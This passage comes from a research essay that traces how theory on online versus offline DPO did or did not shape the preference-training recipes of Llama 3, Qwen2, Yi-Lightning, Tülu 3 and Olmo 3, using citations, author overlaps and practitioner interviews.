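Several groups also began running DPO in rounds at almost the same time. Xiong and colleagues list two projects as concurrent with their own. In one, Hoang Tran used a small ranking model to label new responses, and the company Snorkel AI released the result. In the other, Yuan and colleagues had the language model judge its own responses. The projects differed in details such as the reference policy, which Tran replaced after each round and Xiong and colleagues kept fixed. DPO had appeared in May 2023 and Meta's account of its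 training rounds in July, so anyone who had read both could have combined the two ideas without needing a proof.

Dates are less useful as evidence of influence for later models, because there are more possible causes. Meta put online reinforcement learning at the centre of training for Llama 4 (April 2025), after most of the papers in the table had appeared. But DeepSeek had introduced R1-Zero only three months earlier, and R1-Zero's success is at least as plausible a reason for Meta's change as the papers are.

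### Citations

By June 2024, six papers had argued for fresh responses or against offline DPO: those by Xiong, by Guo, by Xu and Fu, by Tajwar, by Tang and by Song, each with colleagues. The next table shows which of them developers cited in four reports from the second half of that year. Swamy and colleagues' paper came too late to be cited in any of the four.

| Report | Text searched | Papers cited | Purpose of the citation |
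|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Passage on DPO | None | – |
| Qwen2 | Reference list | None | – |
| Tülu 3 | Account of online DPO | Guo and colleagues | A method that the team tried and dropped |
| Yi-Lightning | Reference list | Xiong and colleagues | Offline DPO followed by online DPO |

A search by surname alone would add false matches, because the Qwen2 team cited a different Xiong for work on long documents, and 01.AI cited a different Guo for a programming model.

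All four teams cited Rafailov and colleagues' paper for DPO itself. Developers named the source when they adopted an outside algorithm, so the fact that they hardly mentioned the six papers is some evidence that those papers mattered less to them. The evidence isn't strong, because teams are expected to cite the algorithms they use but may not think to mention an argument that persuaded them.

The Llama team did read work critical of DPO. It added a term to the loss that raises the probability of preferred responses, and credited the idea to two 2024 papers, by Pang and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues. Song and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues for the finding that DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely. Kim and colleagues list Pang and colleagues' method, which samples new responses between rounds of DPO, among the variants of on-policy DPO. The Llama team therefore knew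 of at least one paper on this kind of sampling, but cited it only for the extra term.

The team credited Meta's own earlier work for the rounds. It wrote that it followed Llama 2 in repeating its methods over six rounds, and that it collected preferences in a similar way. It also described its rejection sampling as consistent with Anthropic's 2022 paper. This suggests that Meta kept an established process and replaced the algorithm inside it. The team said it used recent comparisons because they were closer to what the policy would write. That reason matches the argument in the research, but Meta had already given a similar one in 2023 for refreshing its reward model.

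The Qwen2 report is less informative because it covers preference training in only five sentences. It cites one paper for DPO and one for an optimizer that limits the loss of other abilities during preference training. The optimizer paper has six authors, all of whom had also worked on the first Qwen report. The Qwen2 report gives no source for the idea of online DPO, which may have come from inside the company or from an uncited paper.

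### Yi-Lightning

Yi-Lightning is a mixture-of-experts model from 01.AI, a Chinese company. It first appeared on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard on 16 October 2024, tied for sixth place with a version of Grok-2. Its score was 1287, two points above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

01.AI trained a reward model in two stages, a procedure it credited to Anthropic's 2022 paper and the first Qwen report. The first stage used public preference datasets, and the second used people's ratings of responses from several checkpoints of Yi-Lightning's supervised fine-tuning. The reward model then labelled the data for DPO.

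For the offline stage of DPO, the fine-tuned model generated several responses to each prompt at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. The team paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and kept the pair only if the gap between their scores was large enough. These pairs were on-policy at the start of training.

The online stage had two rounds. In each, the most recent model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the reward model chose a pair for the next round of training. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* describes this sequence as "inspired by recent work on iterative DPO training", for which it cites Qwen2's report and the paper by Xiong and colleagues.

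That is a direct statement of influence from a company with a leading model about the choice between offline and online training. It is stronger evidence than an ordinary citation, which may only acknowledge related work. But the company names two sources, and the details of its method are closer to Qwen2's. Both companies completed an offline stage before starting an online one, and both described this as "two sequential stages: offline and online training". Both used a reward model to choose the best and worst of several responses. In Xiong and colleagues' framework, by contrast, old comparisons stay in the training data throughout, and the two responses in a pair come from policies with different roles.

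01.AI's use of separate rounds is closer to the theory of Xiong and colleagues, in which the learner also collects a whole batch before each update. Rounds also had an engineering advantage for 01.AI. DPO needs the reference policy's probability for every response in the data. Because the responses didn't change within a round, the team could calculate these probabilities once and store them, instead of keeping the reference model in memory during training. This would not have worked with new responses at every training step.

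The two documents may also share an author. Xiong and colleagues' paper lists a Heng Ji at the University of Illinois, and Yi-Lightning's post-training team includes a Heng Ji. 01.AI's list gives no affiliations, so the name alone doesn't show that they are the same person, but there is some circumstantial evidence that they are. The post-training team also includes a Chujie Zheng, and the report cites a 2024 alignment paper by Chujie Zheng, Ziqi Wang, Heng Ji and two others. Ziqi Wang is another of Xiong's co-authors. If these are the same people, 01.AI may have learned about the research by working with its authors, and the citation would partly be a self-citation.

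01.AI's Yi-Lightning report is good evidence of where the team got the idea, but it doesn't show how much the online rounds improved the model, because 01.AI published no separate results for the offline and online stages. The report also names Qwen2 as a source, but this doesn't show that the research influenced Qwen2, because the Qwen2 report cites none of the six papers.

### Ideas found only in the research

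Adopting a method that only the theory recommends would be better evidence that the theory influenced a developer. Sampling fresh responses doesn't show where a developer got the idea, because Anthropic and Meta were doing it before the theory existed. Methods specific to the theory include Xiong and colleagues' exploring policy, XPO's exploration term, HyPO's penalty for drift on newly sampled responses, and χPO's stronger penalty on rare responses. Xiong and colleagues also proposed a version of DPO that adjusts each pair's loss according to how uncertain the rewards of its two responses are. To estimate that uncertainty in practice, they pointed to earlier work that trained five reward models and measured how much they disagreed.

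None of these ideas appears in the published DPO recipes for Llama 3, Qwen2, Yi-Lightning or Tülu 3. HyPO was too recent for Llama 3 and Qwen2, so its absence there means little. The exploring policy had been public for at least seven months when each report appeared. The part of the theory that matches developers' practice is the part that they, or their competitors, were already using.

Practical difficulty explains some of this. Kim and colleagues say the exploration methods require "complex, often impractical objectives". HyPO needs the reference model's probabilities for newly sampled responses, so 01.AI would have had to give up its memory saving to use it. But χPO changes only one line of DPO, so practical difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

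Developers may also have left out exploration because their labeller differed from the one the theory assumes. In the theory, each new label provides information about people's preferences, so a learner benefits from comparisons whose outcome is hard to predict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice between two responses with equal rewards provides more than five times as much information as one between responses 3 points apart, if the features of the responses differ by the same amount. 01.AI instead discarded offline pairs with similar scores, to limit the effect of errors in the reward model. This was sensible because the labels came from that model, which was already trained. Its labels for pairs with similar scores would have added no new information about people and were more likely to be wrong.

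The Llama team also discarded close pairs, although its labels came from people who could have provided new information. So even where the theory's assumptions fit better, the developer's choice of which comparisons to collect didn't match the theory.

One of the substitutes that Xiong and colleagues suggest for their exploring policy does resemble what 01.AI did. They propose comparing an ordinary response with the best of $n$ samples, and note that choosing the best of $n$ moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most

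$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

01.AI compared the best of 16 samples with another of the same 16. The KL divergence between best-of-16 sampling and the policy is at most about 1.8 nats, so both responses stay fairly close to what the policy normally writes. However, Qwen2's team had already selected pairs from several samples, and Meta had used best-of-$n$ sampling for Llama 2, so 01.AI's choice isn't evidence of the theory's influence either.

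The Qwen2.5 team started with the questions whose responses differed most in score because of how GRPO works. This resembles exploration, but a developer can adopt a practice consistent with the theory without having used the theory.

Developers do adopt specific ideas from research. Besides DPO itself, the Llama team took its extra loss term from published papers, and the Allen Institute took its method of building preference pairs for Olmo 3 from Geng and colleagues. Adding either idea to existing training took few extra resources, and both improve offline training on recorded pairs. The Olmo 3 case is probably the best-documented example of research changing a developer's preference data, and that research gave a reason to keep using offline data.

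### Theory that followed practice

Researchers often said they were explaining results others had already found. Song and colleagues wrote that they "supplement these mostly empirical observations with a rigorous theoretical explanation", referring to experiments by Tang, Tajwar and Xu. Kim and colleagues set out to explain why developers and researchers were already seeing large gains from on-policy DPO. Their paper appeared in January 2026, 18 months after Qwen2's report.

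Xiong and colleagues drew even more directly on developers' methods, and called their setting "motivated by the practical applications". One of their theorems assumes that the old and new datasets are of similar size, which they justified as realistic by citing Llama 2. They also argued that a fixed dataset is unlikely to cover the responses a trained policy produces, citing Anthropic's 2022 paper, in which a policy reached a KL divergence of more than 25 from its starting point. At a divergence of 25, the policy's typical responses are about 72 billion times as likely as they were before training.

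The theory's practical substitutes for the exploring policy came partly from the same companies. Anthropic was the source for using different checkpoints, and Meta for varying the sampling temperature. So when 01.AI varied the temperature for Yi-Lightning, it could have been following the theory, Meta's report, or its own experience.

A theory that explains known results can still influence developers who don't have those results. *RLHF Workflow* credits Xiong and colleagues with formally describing what Anthropic and Meta had done. Its purpose was to give open-source developers a recipe they could reproduce. The team published models, datasets and code, and replaced costly human labels with a preference model trained on public data. Here research passed on a practice that large companies already had. That is a more modest influence than discovering the practice, but it may have mattered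 a great deal to smaller groups.

### Researchers who work for developers

Much of this research was done by the developers themselves, so it wasn't an outside influence on them. Tang's team worked at Google DeepMind and Lanchantin's at Meta, and both companies could learn the results from their own employees without reading a paper.

Some of the researchers also built models. Thomas Mesnard, a co-author of Guo and colleagues' paper, is the first author listed on Google's 2024 report on its Gemma models. Charline Le Lan worked on Gemma and co-wrote *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Knowledge could therefore pass between the research and the models' development without a citation, though this overlap doesn't show that Google trained Gemma with any particular method.

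The papers are also less independent than their number suggests, because they share authors. Calandriello's co-authors include Yunhao Tang, the lead author of the study that compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence, and Bilal Piot, who worked on Guo and colleagues' paper. Three of the 2024 papers on online preference training therefore came from overlapping teams. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three unconnected groups, though the later experiments at Meta and elsewhere found similar gains.

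Theory papers also often had authors from both universities and companies. Xiong and colleagues worked at the University of Illinois, Salesforce and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Four of them, including Wei Xiong and Hanze Dong, also wrote *RLHF Workflow* with others at Salesforce and Illinois. These four used the theory they had developed to train and release models, so the research clearly influenced what they built, but this is not evidence that the theory persuaded anyone else.

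A company affiliation doesn't always mean a link to a leading language model. One of Song's co-authors was also at Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving vehicles, and one of Kim's was at KRAFTON, a South Korean games company. The coverage proofs came mainly from Carnegie Mellon and Cornell. Of all the work in this field, they best fit the usual picture of university researchers studying methods from outside, and they are among the papers that developers' reports cite least.

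### Why a missing citation proves little

In technical reports, developers usually cite the algorithms, datasets and benchmarks they used, but seldom the papers that convinced them to choose one procedure over another. An engineer might read Tang and colleagues' experiments, decide to sample new responses more often, and see no reason to cite the paper, because the change requires no new algorithm. Companies also have commercial reasons to say little about how they reached a decision.

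Influence can also pass through several steps. A team that copied Yi-Lightning's method might cite only 01.AI, although 01.AI had drawn on Xiong and colleagues, who had drawn on Anthropic and Meta. Ideas can also spread through talks, shared code and new employees, which may leave no citation.

How much a missing citation means depends on the report. The Qwen2 team's five sentences left little room to discuss its reasons. The Llama team wrote at length and cited papers for details as small as a term with a weight of 0.2, so the fact that it cited none of the six papers is more informative. But this suggests at most that the team didn't see those papers as the source of its method.

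Citations can also make a paper seem more influential than it was. The Tülu 3 team's reference to Guo and colleagues shows that the paper affected what the team tried, but not what it kept. A team may also cite a theoretical paper to support a decision it had already made. 01.AI avoided most of that ambiguity by writing that the earlier work had inspired its method, but few other developers have been so explicit.

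## What practitioners say changed their methods

People who train language models mostly explain the choice between offline and online methods by what each costs to run. They say online sampling became routine because of reasoning models, which learn from answers that a program can check. Some also credit controlled experiments, but practitioners rarely mention the coverage proofs.

Much of this testimony comes from Nathan Lambert, who worked on RLHF at Hugging Face and then at the Allen Institute, or from his interviews with people at other developers. It covers open models far better than closed ones, and the speakers are often recalling decisions made a year or more earlier.

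### Why Meta paid people to judge answers

In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor, who led a reasoning team at Meta, said that soon after ChatGPT appeared, many senior people at the company thought reinforcement learning was a dead end and wanted to use supervised fine-tuning alone. Taylor's colleagues, who had just built Galactica, a language model for science that tended to invent citations, disagreed. They wanted a training objective that would teach a model to recognize what it didn't know. Some of them went on to lead preference training for Llama, and Taylor thinks the Llama 2 results proved them right.

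Thomas Scialom, who worked on preference training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, gave the podcast Latent Space a more practical reason. He had millions of dollars to spend on annotation for Llama 2 and first planned to buy 100,000 more written answers, plus a few comparisons because everyone else was collecting them. Within weeks, human evaluations showed that the model's answers were usually better than the annotators' own. Scialom concluded that more written answers would teach the model people's mistakes, whereas people could still pick the better of two answers even if they couldn't have written either one. He said he is terrible at writing haiku but can tell which of two he prefers.

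Swamy and colleagues made a similar argument in March 2025, nearly two years after Llama 2. But Scialom was comparing RLHF with imitation of human answers, not with offline DPO. His experience explains why Meta collected comparisons of its own models' responses, but it offers little evidence of how recent those responses had to be.

By the time of Llama 3, the team used almost no human-written answers, and Llama 2 wrote the responses for the first round of fine-tuning. When the hosts asked how much of the improvement came from RLHF and how much from supervised fine-tuning, Scialom said 100% came from RLHF. But Llama 3 also went through supervised fine-tuning in every round, so he was probably counting training on responses chosen by the reward model as part of RLHF.

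### PPO's memory cost and DPO's simplicity

Taylor told Lambert that large companies usually choose DPO for practical reasons. He said outsiders wrongly assume these companies found it fundamentally better. His example was a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3. At two bytes per parameter, one copy takes about 810 gigabytes. If PPO's four networks were all that size, they would need more than three terabytes, not counting the gradients and other values stored during training.

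Taylor argued that a larger budget doesn't remove this constraint, because a company with more chips trains a bigger model and runs out of memory again. The Llama 3 report said that DPO performed better than PPO, so limited computing resources may not have been the only reason for choosing it. Taylor worked on reasoning and agents, and said that his colleagues knew more about the rest of post-training.

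In the same conversation, Lambert guessed that Meta had calculated the reference model's probabilities in advance, as 01.AI did for Yi-Lightning, but Taylor did not confirm it. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that doing this halves DPO's peak memory use. DPO then needs only one large network and can run on the software that a developer already uses for ordinary training.

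The same problem affected smaller groups. In a Stanford lecture in May 2024, *Life after DPO*, Lambert said that a 70-billion-parameter policy and a second model of the same size could barely fit on the large cluster of Google chips his team was using for PPO.

DPO was easy to implement, but it didn't work well immediately. According to the lecture, the Zephyr team found that it needed an unusually low learning rate, about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Some teams also preferred online training despite the extra work. *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, an early post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes the developers of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model from Berkeley. They acknowledged that DPO was simpler to implement but chose an online method. Starling scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr, though the two models also learned from different preference data.

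Archit Sharma, one of the inventors of DPO, describes the trade-off similarly in *The Post-Training Frontier* (2026). He lists the difficulties of RLHF as fitting a value function (the critic's job), slow sampling and sensitivity to settings. He calls DPO simple and effective, but says its drawback is that it "does not leverage online data".

### Faster sampling

Sampling was slow because developers' training software generated text inefficiently. Lambert said in May 2024 that generation for PPO was very slow without specialized tools such as vLLM, which is designed to produce many responses quickly.

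Hu (2024), in an August engineering guide, explains why such tools first helped developers who trained in rounds. PPO constantly alternates between generating text and updating the policy, and each task needs its own optimizations. DPO in rounds separates the two tasks. A developer can generate a whole batch with a tool such as vLLM, shut it down, and then train, so the machines never need to hold all the models at once. Hu says a typical run takes 3 to 10 rounds of 10,000 to 20,000 samples each, while PPO takes 50 to 100 rounds of sampling and training. He describes iterative DPO as a compromise between online and offline training, and says its main attraction is convenience.

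Online training at every step also requires a system that keeps sending new weights to the machines that generate text. By 2026 developers could buy this as a service. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert says that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Fireworks for a training run partly because Fireworks could transfer weights quickly, though he adds that he doesn't know all the details.

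Neither Lambert nor Hu measured how much time the new software saved. Even with the new software, generating responses still used most of the compute in Olmo 3's online training. Faster software therefore better explains how online training became manageable than why developers wanted it.

### AI judges instead of human labellers

New responses had to be judged by people, which was expensive. Lambert estimated that Meta was spending more than $10 million on human preference data. The method was also hard to get right. In the summer of 2023, his team at Hugging Face copied Meta's weekly schedule, having the labelling company Scale AI label new responses each week and retraining its models on them, but unlike Meta it saw no improvement. "We just didn't really know what we were doing," he told Taylor.

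On RewardBench, a test of reward models that Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, general-purpose language models acting as judges did worse than the best trained reward models. A few months later, Lambert still called it an open question whether AI feedback could completely replace human feedback. In his 2026 course, he teaches that AI feedback works just as well as human feedback for DPO and similar methods.

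Taylor had also doubted that language models could judge their own work, until an experiment at Meta changed his mind. The team sampled responses from a Llama 2 model and used them to train several reward models, each built on a different base model. Better base models consistently produced better reward models. Since the training samples were the same, Taylor concluded that the ability to judge came from the base model. If he is right, reward models improve with each new generation of base models, even without more human labels.

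Sharma says that training on human preferences can make a model use too many emojis or agree with the user too readily, and that an AI judge following written principles gives a developer more precise control.

Cheap judgements from AI models removed an obstacle to labelling at every step of online training. They also made offline training easier, because a developer could use the same AI judges to build a fixed dataset such as UltraFeedback.

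### Verifiable rewards

Attitudes began to change before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In December 2024, Lambert said that people had become more optimistic about reinforcement learning since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He said that a year earlier he would have discussed PPO versus DPO, but that debate was now "on the back burner".

Taylor had explained the appeal a few months before. The goal in reasoning is a correct final answer, and next-token prediction doesn't train for that directly. He recalled that Galactica solved about 48% of GSM8K problems on its first attempt but found a correct answer to 98% within 100 attempts. The model could solve many problems that it didn't solve reliably, so a developer who can sample many answers and check them has plenty of correct ones to reinforce.

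Automatic checks also removed much of the memory cost that had made DPO attractive. Leaving aside any extra copy of the policy that generates responses, the methods need these large networks:

| Method | Networks in memory |
|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic, reward model, reference |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reward model, reference |
| GRPO with automatic checks | Policy, reference |
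| GRPO with automatic checks and no KL penalty | Policy |
| DPO | Policy, reference |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy |

In *Q&A 3*, a session from his course, Lambert explains why developers often omit the KL penalty when they use verifiable rewards. The penalty protects against errors in a learned reward model, whereas verifiable rewards check whether an answer is correct instead of estimating what people want. When his team trained Tülu 3 this way, the models learned maths without getting worse at unrelated tasks. DeepSeek, however, kept the penalty for R1.

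Sharma says developers changed their methods because preferences are unreliable. People's judgements are inconsistent, models of those judgements are worse, and a policy learns to exploit both. Automatic checks on maths, code and science problems are harder to exploit, though he adds that developers can't make every task verifiable.

Staff at the closed laboratories have given similar accounts, though the published summaries are brief. Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, spoke at NeurIPS in December 2025. The notes to Latent Space's *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* describe the 2023 arguments over PPO and DPO as an earlier stage, and say that the important advances now concern data quality and how far developers can trust the reward. A fuller version on the podcast site Podverse adds that RLHF and training with verifiable rewards use the same kind of algorithm and differ only in their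 input data. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* covers why people once thought reinforcement learning too finicky and how scale made it work. Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* reports that Yi Tay's team at Google DeepMind grew from about a dozen researchers to more than 300 as the company turned to reasoning. These summaries show heavy investment in online training, but they do not compare it with offline DPO.

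A developer that had built a system for training reasoning could use the same system to train on preferences. Lambert predicted in his textbook that spending on reasoning models would bring developers back to reinforcement learning for preferences. Finbarr Timbers, who had worked with Lambert at the Allen Institute, says in Interconnects that this is roughly what happened. After R1, DPO disappeared from most leading recipes, and developers moved preferences into the rewards of the reinforcement learning stage. On-policy distillation was then easy to add because it needs only a few changes to existing reinforcement learning code.

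Lambert has another explanation for DPO's decline, which he calls a hypothesis. A model such as Olmo 3 first learns to imitate several stronger models, which leaves faults that DPO can fix. Companies that generate their fine-tuning data with their own models have fewer such faults, so DPO helps them less. His course lists four models from 2025 that still used DPO: Olmo 3, Hugging Face's SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which included it in an offline stage, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which ran it on partly fresh responses.

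### Practitioners who credit the research

Lambert's textbook cites controlled experiments by Xu and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues, and a 2024 team led by Hamish Ivison, which included Lambert, as evidence that reinforcement learning beats DPO. But he describes DPO as only "a hair behind" and thinks data often matters far more than the algorithm.

He presented early results from the Ivison study in his May 2024 lecture. The team first trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on UltraFeedback. Replacing DPO with PPO improved scores on more of the tests, with the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2. Larger reward models and additional prompts had mixed effects. The team summarized the results as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

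Six months later, a team that included Lambert and Ivison, who had produced some of the evidence for PPO, released Tülu 3. The earlier experiments gave the team a reason to test PPO again, but DPO did slightly better in the new setting and needed far less compute, so they used DPO for general preferences.

Lambert's course now uses the theory's vocabulary, describing DPO as limited by the coverage of its dataset. It teaches that DPO has a slightly lower ceiling than online training and leads to a good model but not the best one. The lecture cites the experiments by Xu and by Tajwar but none of the coverage proofs. Hu traces DPO's weakness to familiar problems in offline reinforcement learning, such as training on responses unlike the model's own without correcting for the difference. Engineers with a background in reinforcement learning could have known about these problems before anyone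 proved them for DPO.

What companies were doing also persuaded people directly. Lambert told Taylor about a recent "light bulb moment," when he concluded that open developers should generate many responses with their own models and label them. He contrasted this with UltraFeedback and pointed to the way many laboratories already worked.

*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) gives the clearest account of a research finding being used in a real training run, describing how delta learning, a finding about offline data, became part of Olmo 3. The original research had studied DPO by itself, but in Olmo 3 it was one of several stages that different people were changing at the same time. The team found that one fine-tuned model could score lower than another and still do much better after DPO, so choosing the best model at each stage could give a worse result overall. Some models also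 introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Others did better on tests for invented facts but seemed to invent more in use, which the team traced to a bias towards long answers.

### Fashion, staffing and secrecy

Some causes that practitioners name have little to do with evidence or computing costs. Taylor said that a company's method can depend on which researcher is in charge, that person's favourite technique, and internal politics. Timbers suspects that some recent changes followed fashion more than thorough testing. He points out that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super still had a traditional RLHF stage and gained a great deal from it, although most developers had moved on. He also noticed that the reports on two 2026 models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, gave opposite advice, with one recommending lowering the sampling temperature during training and the other raising it.

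Staffing affects the choice of method because a complicated recipe needs many people to run it. Lambert says that Olmo 3 kept the simple three-stage recipe of Tülu 3 partly because the Allen Institute couldn't coordinate anything larger. Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) gives a similar reason for the recent use of specialist models: separate teams can train them in parallel, then combine them into one student model by on-policy distillation. This can fail if the teams work too independently. NVIDIA reported that specialists trained on different data from the student gave it poor guidance, because its responses were unfamiliar to them.

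Developers also disclose their methods selectively. Lambert warns that published recipes may be more alike than they look, and says that companies are especially reluctant to discuss how they divide computing power between training stages, because this would show where they expect progress. Published descriptions can also mislead. Meta's first summary of Llama 3's training listed both PPO and DPO, and in May 2024 Lambert guessed that PPO came last. Meta's full report, published two months later, described a recipe without PPO.
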